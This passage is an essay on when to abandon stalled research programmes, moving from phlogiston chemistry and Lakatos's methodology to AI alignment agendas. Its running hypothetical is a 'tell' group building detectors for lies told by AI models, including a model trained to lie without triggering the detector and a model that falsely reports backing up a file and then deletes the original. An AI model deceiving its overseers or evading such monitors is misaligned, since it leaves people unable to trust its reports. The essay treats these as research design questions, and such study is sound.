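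At least one eighteenth-century writer, the Scottish geologist James Hutton, used phlogiston in roughly this sense. The science writer Philip Ball describes Hutton's "phlogiston cycle", in which plants take up sunlight as phlogiston, some of it is buried as coal, and the buried phlogiston feeds a fire deep in the earth that powers volcanoes. Hutton was wrong about volcanoes, but his account of plants and coal is right if "phlogiston" is replaced with "energy".

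Lavoisier still tried to explain the heat of burning. He placed it in the oxygen gas, as caloric, and in 1783 he and Pierre-Simon Laplace published a treatise on measuring heat. Chang objects that in Lavoisier's theory other gases contain caloric too, and that Lavoisier had no convincing account of why they do not support burning. Modern chemists would call both sides half right, because the energy depends on the fuel and the oxygen together. Charcoal does not burn in pure nitrogen, and oxygen does not burn by itself. So chemists kept the question of where a fire's heat comes from, but they lost an idea that had some value, that fuels store a power that can pass from one body to another.

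### Phlogiston as electrons

In *The Anatomy of Science* (1926), the American chemist G. N. Lewis compared phlogiston with electrons instead. When magnesium burns, each magnesium atom gives two electrons to an oxygen atom. The two atoms are then oppositely charged, so they attract each other and form the oxide. Chemists call the loss of electrons oxidation and the gain of electrons reduction, even when no oxygen is involved. Electrons weigh almost nothing, and many chemists had believed the same of phlogiston. Lewis thought the theory would never have fallen into disrepute if its defenders had said that a burning substance gives its phlogiston to the oxygen of the air and then combines with that oxygen.

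Lewis was too optimistic about this. By the 1780s most of phlogiston's defenders had already made roughly this repair, and the theory fell anyway.

The comparison also works much better for magnesium than for charcoal. As one reader of the forum essay objected, carbon and oxygen atoms share electrons when carbon burns, and no electron passes outright from one to the other. Chemists still call this oxidation, by a convention that assigns shared electrons to the atom that attracts them more strongly. Lewis knew this, since he had proposed in 1916 that atoms bond by sharing pairs of electrons. The exception is still awkward, because Stahl's followers took charcoal to be nearly pure phlogiston.

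The same reader rightly called the comparison anachronistic. Electrons are in everything, including the calces that Stahl thought had lost their phlogiston and the gas that Priestley thought had hardly any.

Phlogiston also cannot be both energy and electrons. Gold has many free electrons, shines, and conducts better than most metals, but it does not burn. Sulphur has no free electrons, yet it burns well. Being metallic and being a good fuel therefore have different causes, but phlogiston's defenders wanted one ingredient to explain both. Chang answers that the concept would have split in two if chemists had kept developing it. That may be so, but they would first have had to discover that the theory's unifying idea was wrong.

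### What Lavoisier kept

We can give phlogiston theory credit without deciding what phlogiston was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes the philosopher John Worrall on a change in nineteenth-century optics. Augustin Fresnel had thought of light as a vibration in an elastic medium. James Clerk Maxwell replaced the medium with an electromagnetic field, but Fresnel's equations survived. Worrall concluded that the structure of a successful theory, meaning the relations it describes, carries over to the next successful theory, but its account of what the related things are does not.

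Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, argues that the phlogiston theory got some of the world's causal structure right, and that some of its central terms can count as referring to real things. Burning, rusting and breathing are the same kind of process, and smelting reverses it. In the theory, a body can lose phlogiston only if something else takes it up, just as one substance can lose electrons only if another gains them.

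This is a good defence of the people who believed in phlogiston. It gives little support to the claim that dropping phlogiston did harm, because Lavoisier kept these relations and mostly just reversed the direction of the transfer. *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth* (2011) makes the same kind of point with a theorem, using phlogiston and oxygen as an illustration. According to the theorem, if an old theory and its successor both succeed in some area, then under certain conditions the parts of the old theory responsible for its success have counterparts in the new one. The theorem doesn't apply to the likeness of metals, however, because the new theory had no success there.

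### What the loss cost

In *Is Water H2O?* (2012), Chang imagines how chemistry might have developed if phlogiston had survived. Someone puzzling over a weightless thing that passes from body to body might have discovered the conservation of energy early in the nineteenth century, some decades before physicists established it in the 1840s. Others might have reached electrons without first adopting John Dalton's unbreakable atoms, and so understood ions, cathode rays and perhaps radioactivity sooner. Schummer's (2013) review of the book summarizes Chang's case that chemists actually had to develop the same resources again, as electrons and chemical potential.

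No one can test Chang's claim directly, but some kinds of historical evidence would support it. Historians might find people who were using phlogiston to approach the idea of energy or the electron and who stopped because the theory had been discredited. They might also show that the physicists who eventually made these discoveries had struggled because they lacked something phlogiston could have supplied.

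The German physicist Johann Wilhelm Ritter comes closest. In 1800 William Nicholson and Anthony Carlisle used the newly invented battery to decompose water, and were surprised that hydrogen came off at one wire while the oxygen combined with the other, almost two inches away. If the current was breaking up particles of water, it was unclear why the two parts did not appear together. Ritter proposed that water was an element after all, which combined with negative electricity at one wire to make hydrogen and with positive electricity at the other to make oxygen. This is Cavendish's theory of water with negative electricity in place of phlogiston. Ritter was wrong about water being an element but partly right about the hydrogen, since water does take up electrons at the wire where hydrogen forms. However, he did this work after most chemists had dropped phlogiston, so its defeat had not prevented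 him from developing the theory.

Kusch doubts that phlogiston would have led anyone to electrons. More than two dozen eighteenth-century authors had connected it with electricity, but they disagreed about what phlogiston and electricity were, and most of their ideas conflicted with those of Cavendish, Kirwan and Priestley. Martinus van Marum, the most respected expert on the connection, decided in 1785 that Lavoisier's system suited his electrical research better. Kusch also complains that Odling and Lewis had in mind a quickly tidied-up phlogiston and ignored how many different versions chemists had held.

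Chang's shortcut around the atom looks doubtful too. SHiPS, a teaching resource on the history of science, notes that chemists arrived at the full modern idea of oxidation and reduction only once a model of the atom let them describe it as a transfer of electrons. As for energy, around 1800 London had a remarkable group of people, including Count Rumford, Humphry Davy and Thomas Young, who held that heat was a form of motion. Their idea became part of the physics of energy, and it did not depend on phlogiston. (Cavendish belonged to this group as well, so the two ideas could at least live in one head.)

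A smaller loss is easier to establish. For about a generation, a worse explanation of chlorine replaced a better one. Scheele obtained the gas in 1774 by treating muriatic acid with a manganese mineral, and he named it dephlogisticated muriatic acid because he thought the mineral had taken phlogiston out of the acid. Anyone who identified phlogiston with hydrogen, as Kirwan did, could have read that name as a correct description, because chlorine is what remains of the acid without its hydrogen. Lavoisier's followers renamed it oxygenated muriatic acid because they mistakenly believed it contained oxygen, an error Davy corrected in 1810.

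### Keeping the theory or salvaging from it

Even so, chemists could have avoided the mistake about chlorine without believing in phlogiston or spending years working on it. A follower of Lavoisier only had to salvage Scheele's interpretation by keeping it on record as an alternative to his own that might still be right.

The forum essay criticises Lavoisier's followers, but it too recommends salvage. It argues that phlogiston's insights belonged inside Lavoisier's system, because chemists could investigate what a compound was made of and correct their account of it, whereas nobody could analyse phlogiston. Chang goes further and thinks chemists should have kept developing phlogiston as a theory.

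Chang cites the historian Douglas Allchin's finding that many chemists accepted oxygen to account for weights and kept phlogiston to account for what we would call energy. Chang also lists several chemists, many of them German-speaking, who sought a compromise or stayed neutral, including Gren and Johan Gadolin. Using oxygen and phlogiston together was close to the combination Odling later wished for, but it did not produce the concept of energy. It was hardly a fair trial, since most chemists had lost interest by then.

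Davy had a better chance of restoring phlogiston. He was a leading electrochemist, disliked almost every major part of Lavoisier's chemistry, and tried out several systems that brought phlogiston back. Until at least 1810 some people hoped, and others feared, that he would succeed, but he never did.

Anyone who wanted to keep phlogiston also had to choose between versions of it. Chang's route from phlogiston to electrons works only if phlogiston is weightless, but Kirwan had good reasons for preferring a phlogiston he could collect in a jar and weigh.

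Chemists did not return to phlogiston even after Lavoisier's other ideas began to fail. Chang's own explanation is that they had come to think of all substances as built from stable parts with definite weights, which left no place for an ingredient that gave other bodies their qualities. If he is right, a few loyal chemists could have kept the theory going, but hardly anyone else would have used their findings.

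Klein (2014) disputes this picture of two separate traditions. Klein emphasises chemists' ways of explaining chemical change, their quantitative methods, and the ideas about chemical substances they had established decades before the 1770s. If Klein is right, Lavoisier's followers could have understood the problems phlogiston theory left unsolved well enough to take them over.

The oxygen chemists had taken over a great deal from phlogiston chemistry, including Priestley's new gas and Cavendish's discovery about water. The history gives much stronger support for taking over the remaining explanations too than for keeping the theory. Those explanations would have filled a few pages, and we have no good evidence that chemists would have done more with them if phlogiston theory had lasted longer.

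### How far alignment resembles chemistry

Phlogiston's defenders had another theory to adopt. Blumenthal points out that French chemists felt no general sense of crisis about phlogiston until 1785, by which time Lavoisier had a nearly complete replacement. Antoine Fourcroy, one of Lavoisier's assistants, recalled that Lavoisier had been truly alone in his opinion from 1777 until 1785.

People often drop a stalled alignment agenda without having a replacement, as MIRI did when it gave up on its 2017 project. Lavoisier had to explain Priestley's and Cavendish's results to win the argument, so most of them ended up in his theory. When an agenda closes with no rival, nobody is under similar pressure to explain its results, so it is more important to salvage them deliberately.

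A young agenda may also have explained very little. If the group behind the imaginary tell agenda cannot explain how a model represents a lie, or why their detector misses some lies, abandoning the agenda would mean losing mostly potential explanatory power, which nobody can measure and its supporters can easily exaggerate.

Chemists had plenty of time. If they did need a century to recover the idea that metals share an ingredient, the delay was unfortunate but not disastrous. Soares had a deadline, and for him an idea recovered ten years late could be worthless. But a deadline also makes each researcher's time more valuable elsewhere. That favours preserving a stalled agenda's ideas in a written record, which takes very little time, over continuing the agenda just in case.

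The comparison with chemistry is weakest on methods. Priestley and Lavoisier both heated calces with burning lenses and collected the gases, so a chemist could change sides without changing much in his laboratory. An alignment agenda commits researchers to a method as well as a theory. If the tell group abandons its detectors and turns to interrogating models, it leaves behind software, a collection of recorded lies, and a lot of practical knowledge that nobody has written down. The method can also fail while the theory is true. For example, lies might leave a trace that takes an hour to read, which would be too slow for a company that wants to check every answer.

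Outsiders can salvage results from an abandoned research program only if they have access to them. Priestley published volumes of experiments, including many that puzzled him, and Lavoisier made good use of them. MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default, so outsiders could salvage little from the project it later abandoned.

The story of phlogiston is a weak reason to keep stalled agendas alive, but a much better reason to write down what an agenda explained before dropping it.

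### What to write down before leaving

An inventory of this kind would first list each thing the agenda explained and whether any other agenda explains it as well. For each explanation, it should also give a result that the explanation predicted and a mere restatement of the observation would not have. Phlogiston's account of smelting meets this requirement because it led Priestley to try hydrogen on lead calx. The theory's account of why metals shine made no such prediction, so a chemist would have been wise to record it only as a hint.

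The other entries cover what people tend to forget once they have moved on. The table shows what a fair-minded chemist might have written around 1790, next to what the tell group might write.

| Entry | Phlogiston | The tell agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that stand without the core claim | Charcoal, fat or hydrogen turns many calces into metal | The detector catches 82% of lies on unfamiliar topics |
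| Hints that no other theory offers | Metals may be alike because they share an ingredient | Different models may represent lying in a similar way |
| Rival readings of one result | Chlorine is muriatic acid without phlogiston, or with added oxygen | Missed lies leave no trace, or the training examples were poor |
| Results nobody can explain | Water treated with nitrous vapour turns blue, then green | Tricks that help on one model hurt on another |
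| Tools and materials | Ways of collecting gases over water and mercury | Thousands of true and false statements with recorded activity |
| Reasons to come back | Someone isolates an ingredient common to all metals | Someone builds a more precise way to read internal activity |

The wording of the entries affects how long they stay useful. In 1800 the astronomer William Herschel detected invisible heating rays from the sun, now called infrared, and described them as rays of caloric. Joseph Banks, the president of the Royal Society, advised him to say "radiant heat", since "caloric" would suggest that he had adopted a system of chemistry he had probably never examined. Herschel gladly made the change. The tell group could likewise record that certain activity rises when a model has been told to give a false answer, without claiming that this activity is the model's intention to deceive.

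## Progressive and degenerating programmes, and the problem of when to stop

A group that has written such an inventory still has to decide whether to abandon the agenda, and a failed test will not settle that decision. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a theory alone, because they need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it. When the prediction fails, they know that the theory or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but not which. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem.

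### Why a repair is always possible

Let C be an agenda's core claim, A₁ to Aₙ its auxiliary assumptions, and O the observation they jointly predict. A failed test then gives this argument:

- If C and A₁ and … and Aₙ are all true, O will happen.
- O does not happen.
- Therefore at least one of C, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

The argument gives no reason to blame C in particular. Suppose the tell group's detector misses a batch of lies. Lying may leave no trace inside the model. But the detector may also have been reading the wrong part of the network, the training examples may have been unlike the test, or the model may have believed what it wrote and so not been lying. The group can keep its core claim by blaming any of the last three, and if the next test fails too, it can blame another.

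Astronomers twice faced this choice over Newton's theory of gravity. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its predicted path. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He calculated where an unknown planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury was straying too, so Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, near the sun. Astronomers searched for decades, but there is no such planet. Newton's theory was at fault this time, and Einstein's explained the orbit in 1915. Le Verrier's two repairs were equally good logically.

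The faulty assumption can also be about the instrument. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines that the radio observatory at Jodrell Bank reports objects orbiting a star in a way that contradicts the best theory of gravity. Astronomers could give up either that theory or the theory of radio waves they used to work out the objects' positions.

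Since someone can always find a repair, having one is no evidence for an agenda. Lakatos's idea was to judge the repairs.

### Lakatos's conditions

Lakatos gave his fullest account in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). He argued against "naive falsificationism", the view that scientists should reject a theory once a test has refuted it. He replied that every theory conflicts with some results from the day someone proposes it, so this rule would eliminate all of science at once.

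Lakatos therefore judged research programmes, each a series of theories that share a hard core. Scientists in a programme agree to keep the core when a prediction fails and to revise the auxiliary assumptions around it, which he called the protective belt. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravity, and the belt included assumptions about the number of planets and how the atmosphere bends light.

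Scientists do not always protect a programme's core from refutation. In *Imre Lakatos and a Theory of Rationality*, Allan (2016) endorses Musgrave's objection that not all of Newton's followers decided to treat the core as irrefutable, since some suggested changing the law of gravity itself. Allan adds that even Lakatos admitted one can identify a programme's core only with hindsight. A group that wants to judge its own agenda by Lakatos's criteria should therefore write down its core claim before the tests begin.

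A good programme also has what Lakatos called a positive heuristic, a rough plan for developing the belt. Newton began with a single point-like planet circling a fixed sun. He then let the sun move, added more planets, turned the points into balls, set them spinning and let them attract one another. He knew the first model was false, and his plan led him to make most of the changes before any observation required them. The tell group might similarly plan to start with one-sentence lies about geography and move on to lies that a model keeps up over a long task. It would expect its first detector to fail on the long tasks and would already know what to try next.

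To judge a programme, take its successive theories T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each changes the belt to deal with some failure and keeps everything its predecessor got right. Lakatos's conditions are:

- **Theoretical progress:** each new theory predicts a novel fact, one that was unexpected or even impossible according to earlier knowledge.
- **Empirical progress:** tests confirm some of these new predictions.
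- **Verdict:** the series is progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating if it does not.

Lakatos applied the first condition to every step, but asked only that tests confirm a new prediction "every now and then". A programme can thus survive a long run of failed predictions if each revision makes a new testable prediction and tests confirm some of them.

Another example of a known pattern does not count as novel, so someone who believes that all swans are white makes no progress by finding another white swan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes an amendment by Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar. Under this amendment, a fact that people already knew counts as novel if no rival predicts it and nobody designed the programme's core to explain it. Mercury's orbit therefore counts in Einstein's favour, because he built his theory to solve other problems.

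Lakatos called a repair "ad hoc" if it predicted nothing new, if its new predictions all failed, or if it made a successful prediction that had nothing to do with the programme's plan. He saw the third fault in much of the social psychology of his day. It is also a danger in machine learning, where researchers can try many changes quickly. If the tell group makes forty unrelated adjustments to its detector, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to help by luck, it should expect two to do so (40 × 0.05 = 2).

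### Applying the conditions

Kirwan and Priestley's repair, which identified phlogiston with hydrogen, met both conditions for being progressive. In 1782, no rival theory gave a reason to expect that hydrogen would turn a calx into metal, but it did. Hydrogen is not phlogiston, though, so a progressive repair can be false even though it supports further work on the programme.

Scheele's repair, which treated heat as a compound of phlogiston and oxygen, made only theoretical progress because the weight loss it predicted did not occur. His prediction was as risky as Priestley's, and nobody could have used Lakatos's conditions to tell which repair was better before the experiments were done.

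Now suppose the tell group revises its account after each of three failed tests.

| Failed test | Revised account | New prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses lies in long tasks | The model settles on a lie well before writing it | The trace appears several sentences earlier | The group finds it there |
| The detector misses lies in a larger model | Larger models spread the trace over many layers | Reading all the layers together will reveal the missed lies | It reveals none of them |
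| The all-layer detector misses lies in a third model | That model had persuaded itself, so it was not lying | None | Nothing to test |

The first revision is progressive. The second makes theoretical progress only, and the third makes none, so by then the agenda is degenerating.

The group could still improve the third revision by testing whether a model that has persuaded itself of something false relies on it later. For example, a model that believes its own false report of having backed up a file should go on to delete the original, even when its task depends on keeping the file. If the group instead attributes every missed lie to self-persuasion, the core claim becomes true by definition, regardless of how models behave.

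### Feyerabend's objection

How many such revisions should the group allow itself? Lakatos gave no number, and his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend, in the same 1970 volume, argued that he could not. The argument goes:

1. A theory that fails a test may recover, so it is unwise to drop it at once. (This was Lakatos's own case against naive falsificationism.)
2. A programme that has been degenerating for years may also recover.
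3. Without a time limit, its supporters can always say that it needs longer, so the standard never requires anyone to stop.
4. Any time limit is arbitrary, because a reason to wait until then is also a reason to wait a little longer.
5. The standard therefore either forbids nothing or depends on an arbitrary date.

Feyerabend concluded that Lakatos kept his standards as a "verbal ornament". According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, Feyerabend later called Lakatos's whole methodology "anarchism in disguise".

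History supports the second premise. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that all atoms are made of hydrogen atoms, so the atomic weight of every pure element should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. But careful measurements put chlorine's at about 35.5. Prout's followers blamed impure samples, and in trying to prove it they overturned one accepted method of purification after another.

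As Lakatos tells the story, the chemist Jean Stas grew tired of this and in 1860 declared that the idea had no foundation. Jean Charles Marignac replied at once that Stas's measurements were excellent but that imperfect methods might still explain the discrepancy. In 1886 William Crookes correctly suggested that some atomic weights were averages over atoms of different weights, though his theories about how to separate those atoms were wrong.

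The answer came after 1910, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy worked out that atoms of one element can differ in weight and still behave identically in every chemical reaction. About three-quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight of 35 and a quarter have a weight of 37, and 0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5. Prout's followers had assumed that chemical methods could separate any two pure elements. (Prout was only roughly right, since atoms also contain neutrons.)

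Schindler points out in *Beyond footnotes* that Lakatos portrayed Prout as defying the figure of 35.5 for chlorine's weight, when Prout believed the weight was 36. This correction does not affect the recovery of Prout's idea, which came half a century after Stas gave up. But the recovery came out of research on radioactivity, which Lakatos himself called a distant programme, so it would probably have happened even if all of Prout's followers had left in 1860. The case is therefore good evidence that a failing programme can recover, but much weaker evidence that anyone has to keep working on it.

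In 1974 Lakatos's follower Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that research explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with research explaining them by heredity. That verdict lasted until 1987, when James Flynn showed that scores had risen too much between generations for heredity to explain the rise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry that Musgrave co-wrote, calls Urbach's paper something of an "own goal".

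These cases show that programmes can recover, but not how often they do, because historians write about the ones that recovered and nobody has counted the ones that didn't.

The fourth premise is weaker. Any exact time limit is arbitrary, but some limits are plainly too long. Someone whose bus was due at noon, for example, should have given up by six o'clock. She can judge this only because she knows roughly how late buses run, but Lakatos's conditions describe a programme's past, not its chances of future success. He accepted that he needed a further assumption, a "whiff" of induction, that programmes with better records tend to get closer to the truth. So Feyerabend was right that the conditions alone do not determine whether anyone should stop.

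### Three replies

Lakatos replied that he was judging programmes, not advising scientists. In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini (2013) reconstructs the exchange as an imaginary dialogue based on both men's writings. The Lakatos of the dialogue says that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, provided she admits its poor record, because hiding the risk would be dishonest. He adds that journals should still refuse papers that merely restate the programme's position or explain away its failures, and that foundations should refuse to fund it.

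Motterlini's Feyerabend answers that this rule would let a thief steal as much as he likes and be praised as an honest man if he admits it. The comparison is unfair because a researcher who tells her funder that her agenda has had no confirmed prediction in four years leaves the funder free to refuse further money, a choice the thief's victims did not have.

His other answer is better. If every foundation refuses, Lakatos has in effect reinstated the prohibition he said he was not issuing, because a researcher who needs a salary, computers and access to a company's models cannot continue without support. Funders would then need to know when to refuse, which is the original problem. If funders had acted on Urbach's verdict in 1974, they would have cut off the research that Flynn's discovery favoured.

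The advice to journals also conflicts with the demand for honesty. If a journal refuses to print the tell group's second and third failures, outsiders will see only the success and think better of the agenda than they should. Editors can reasonably turn down a paper that only restates the core claim, but they should print the failed tests.

Musgrave discussed the objection at length in "Method or Madness". He thought the standard should guide scientific communities but leave individuals free. A community should put most of its effort into progressive programmes, while a few stubborn people carry on with the others. Motterlini's Lakatos makes a similar suggestion and stresses that "most" does not mean "all".

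This is a good answer to why a community shouldn't just wait a little longer, because it doesn't have to choose a single date to stop. It might have twenty people on the tell agenda, then cut them to ten after the second failed revision and to three after the fourth. Nobody could show that ten was better than eleven, but the difference would matter little. The answer works less well for a small agenda. If only three people can run the experiments and one of them leaves, the other two may have to stop, so one person's decision could end the community's work on the agenda.

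Laudan advises researchers to pursue whatever is solving problems fastest, which they can do without deciding whether a programme is finished. An agenda with a poor past deserves work if it is solving problems now. A researcher who leaves an agenda is not predicting that it will never recover, and she can return if it does, so Feyerabend's second premise does not undermine Laudan's advice.

But a rate has to be measured over some period, and the choice of period is as arbitrary as the time limit was and can decide the result. Suppose the tell group solved six problems in its first two years and none in the next three, while a rival solved one every year. The tell group is ahead over the full five years, with 1.2 problems a year against 1, but behind over the last three. Laudan's rule also favours agendas with easy problems, and Wentworth accuses much of alignment research of choosing easy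 problems.

A group can reduce the harm by deciding, before it starts a repair, what result it predicts, how long it will wait for that result, and what it will do if the prediction fails. The tell group might agree that half its members will move to other work if reading all the layers reveals none of the missed lies within a year. The year is arbitrary, but the group would have chosen it before it had a disappointing result to explain away.

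### Predictions about systems that do not exist yet

Le Verrier could test his prediction by asking someone to point a telescope at the sky. The tell group wants to catch lies by AI systems far more capable than today's, and nobody can test a detector on those. The group can only make predictions about present models and add the auxiliary assumption that future ones will be similar in the relevant way. This makes the Duhem problem worse, because if the detector fails today, the group can say that the trace will be clearer in more capable models, and if it works, a critic can say that the trace will disappear in them.

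Better scores on present models are rarely novel predictions. A novel prediction has to be one that people who doubt that lying always leaves a trace would not make, and those people would not be surprised if the detector improved from 82% to 84% after training on more examples.

The tell group could make such a prediction about a model it trains to lie without setting off the group's detector. Most people would expect the model to learn to hide the trace. The core claim implies that the model cannot hide the trace completely, so a new detector built without knowledge of the training should still catch it. If several good attempts at a new detector failed, the group would have few explanations left other than that the core claim is false.

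The group could also use existing models to simulate the step from present to future ones. It would develop its detector using only models that are two years old, write down how well the detector should work on this year's models, and then test it. It could repeat the trial with each new generation. Success would not prove that the detector will work on systems far beyond today's, but repeated failure would be strong evidence against relying on it.

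Zahar's amendment helps agendas that do few experiments. If a theory of how models represent lies explained an oddity that people had noticed years earlier but nobody had in mind when devising the theory, the explanation would count as a novel prediction. Wentworth's work on natural abstraction could earn credit this way, for example by explaining a known similarity between networks that different people trained on different data.

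Some agendas may imply nothing about existing systems. Lakatos wanted scientists to shelter young programmes from powerful rivals for a while, and noted that the theory of heat as the motion of atoms lagged behind its rival for decades before overtaking it in 1905. But he meant programmes whose changes would count as progressive if the rival did not exist. An agenda with no testable predictions does not meet that condition, so its supporters need another reason to continue.

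### When there is no better rival

In Lakatos's account, a failed prediction never defeats a programme by itself. One theory supersedes another when it predicts something new, explains everything the old theory got right, and has some of its new predictions confirmed. He wrote in the volume he edited with Musgrave that "There is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". Many alignment agendas have no rival that meets these conditions.

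The philosopher Ian Hacking took Lakatos to mean that nobody should give up a theory until there is a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this reading because of what Lakatos said about Marxism. Lakatos thought that Marxism's bold predictions had failed, including the prediction that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrially developed society, and that Marxists had explained each failure only after the event. He seems to have thought it reasonable to give up Marxism even though no other programme could predict what would become of capitalism.

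Lakatos also said that setbacks lead most scientists to shelve a programme or switch to an easier one, but that this does not objectively eliminate the programme. The tell group can therefore stop work even if it has no rival programme, but it cannot say that its core claim has been shown to be false.

Even when other agendas exist, they may not be rivals in Lakatos's sense. Debate and the tell agenda could both help catch a deceptive model, but neither has to explain the other's results. Comparing an agenda with the simplest method that does the same job is more useful. Suppose the detector catches 82% of the lies in a test, while a second model that reads only the first model's answers catches 90%, including almost all of those the detector catches. An AI company would then have little use for the detector, even if lying does leave a trace.

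If there is no simple method either, someone has to look for one. Lakatos thought the sooner competition starts, the better. His example was Louis de Broglie, whose 1924 paper led to a successful rival to Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Bohr's programme was already degenerating by then, but Lakatos called the timing a coincidence and wondered what would have happened if de Broglie had published ten years earlier.

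## Whether an agenda is still worth the effort

A group with a degenerating agenda and no rival agenda to join still has to decide what to do next year. The decision depends on what another year of the same work would probably produce and what the same people could do elsewhere. Philosophers call this a question of pursuit-worthiness, meaning whether an idea deserves more work.

### What makes an idea worth pursuing

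*The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit* (Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer 2012) proposes a general form for these judgements, in which it is rational for Y to pursue X if and only if pursuing X serves a set of goals Z. People who disagree about an agenda may have different Ys and Zs in mind. A doctoral student who needs a thesis in three years has good reason to avoid the tell agenda, while a funder who wants one working lie detector by 2035 may have good reason to pay for it.

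An agenda can "serve" a goal either by meeting a fixed standard or by doing better than the alternatives. A funder sorting through applications may need only a fixed standard. A group deciding whether to leave its agenda has to compare, because the agenda could meet any reasonable standard and still be a poor use of its members' time. Duerr and Fischer suggest pursuing project P over project Q if P offers the better trade-off between expected gain and cost. But the best single project may be too expensive to be part of the best set of projects. Šešelja and colleagues imagine a research centre that could spend its whole budget on one excellent theory, or fund a second theory of about the same promise along with a decent third.

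Some good reasons to pursue a theory are not evidence that it is true. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher 2022) gives the example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who began working around 1980 on the theory that bacteria cause many stomach ulcers. Most doctors blamed excess acid, and a well-known study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Fleisher supposes, for illustration, that a reasonable person would have given the bacterial theory a 15% chance. But the theory was testable, so doctors would learn something whether it was right or wrong, and almost nobody was working on it, so two more people could make a large difference. This neglect was slight evidence against the theory, since other researchers had presumably thought it unpromising. Marshall and Warren later won the Nobel prize for their work. Neglect is a weaker reason to pursue a stalled agenda,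 because people have left it after years of trying.

The philosopher Jamie Shaw, developing an argument of Feyerabend's, questioned in 2022 whether anyone can judge in advance if research is worth pursuing. People judge a proposal by what they know now, but the research may overturn that knowledge, so the proper standard would exist only afterwards. *What Should We Do in Science?*, an essay on Shaw's argument, replies that researchers can often foresee that they will get an answer, even if they can't foresee what it will be. Nobody knows whether fusion power will ever be economically viable, for example, but there are good grounds for expecting the big fusion experiments to help settle the question. This is a fair defence of an agenda with a clear test ahead of it, but it does little to support one that can't progress until somebody has a new idea.

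### A worked example

Any numbers for the tell agenda would be guesses, but we can still work out how a guess should change after a year without results. Suppose the group starts out 30% confident that its agenda is sound, meaning that lying leaves a trace its methods could find. Suppose also that each year of work has a 40% chance of producing a good detector if the agenda is sound, and no chance if it is unsound. The chance of success in the first year is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%.

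The first year produces nothing. That would happen 60% of the time with a sound agenda and every time with an unsound one, so the group should become less confident. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agenda is sound is now

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) ≈ 20.5%

and the chance of success in the second year is 40% of that, or about 8.2%. After a second barren year, the chance that the agenda is sound is about 13.4%, and the chance of success in the third year is about 5.3%. In general, if p is the starting confidence and q is the yearly chance of success for a sound agenda, then after n barren years the next year succeeds with probability

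q × p(1 − q)ⁿ / (p(1 − q)ⁿ + 1 − p).

Suppose the same people could instead work on something with a steady 8% chance of success each year. After one year without success, their current agenda is still slightly better, at 8.2%. After two, it is clearly worse and will keep getting worse, so that is the time to switch.

This answer assumes that success is equally valuable on either agenda, that one success ends the search, and that switching takes no time, money or effort. It counts past effort only as evidence about whether the agenda is sound. It also assumes that failure on the alternative would not lower confidence in it. If the alternative were uncertain too, years without success would make it look less promising, and the group might eventually have reason to return to the original agenda.

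The answer also depends heavily on how confident the group was at the start.

| Starting confidence | Year 1 | Year 2, after one barren year | Year 3, after two | Year 4, after three | When to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.9% | At once |
| 30% | 12.0% | 8.2% | 5.3% | 3.4% | After two barren years |
| 50% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 7.1% | After three |
| 70% | 28.0% | 23.3% | 18.3% | 13.4% | After five |

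Two members of the group who began with 30% and 70% confidence in the idea would therefore leave three years apart, even if they saw the same results and neither made a mistake. When colleagues argue about whether to give up, they may be disagreeing about how likely the idea was to work in the first place. It helps if they wrote down their estimates before they started.

When the yearly chance of success is low, a group may be right to leave an agenda even though its failures so far prove very little. Suppose a sound agenda has only a 10% chance of succeeding each year. After two years without success, the group should still be 26% confident that the agenda is sound, only slightly less than at the start, because it never expected quick results. But the chance of success in the next year is only 2.6%, so it may still be right to leave unless success would be worth more than three times as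 much as success on the alternative.

The example also treats a failed year as worthless, which is sometimes wrong. Duerr and Fischer describe "no-lose" arguments for research that will be informative whatever happens. Before 2012, physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider either to find the Higgs boson or to rule it out, and wanted to know either way. The tell group's test on a model trained to hide its lies could also be informative whatever the result. Suppose a clear failure would be worth a twentieth as much as a success, because it would spare other groups the same work. The third year would then be worth 0.053 + 0.947 × 0.05, or about 0.10 of a success, which is more than the alternative's 0.08. A failed year of further adjustments to the old detector would have no such value, because nobody would learn much from it.

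### What it costs to switch

A group that switches agendas usually loses some time learning the new work. Suppose it would lose a full year. If it has two years left before its funding ends, it should stay, since it has an 8.6% chance of success on the old agenda and 8% on the new one. With three years left, it should switch, since its chance is 10.5% if it stays and 15.4% if it switches. The group would lose that year whenever it switched, so the delay affects whether it should switch more than when.

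In *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Nature, 2025), Ryan Hill and colleagues measured, across science, a related penalty for changing research focus. According to Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025), they analysed more than 25 million papers from a 45-year period. They measured the size of each pivot by how much the journals a paper cited differed from those its authors had cited before. About 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared almost everywhere they looked, including among scientists who turned to Covid-19 when interest in it was extremely high.

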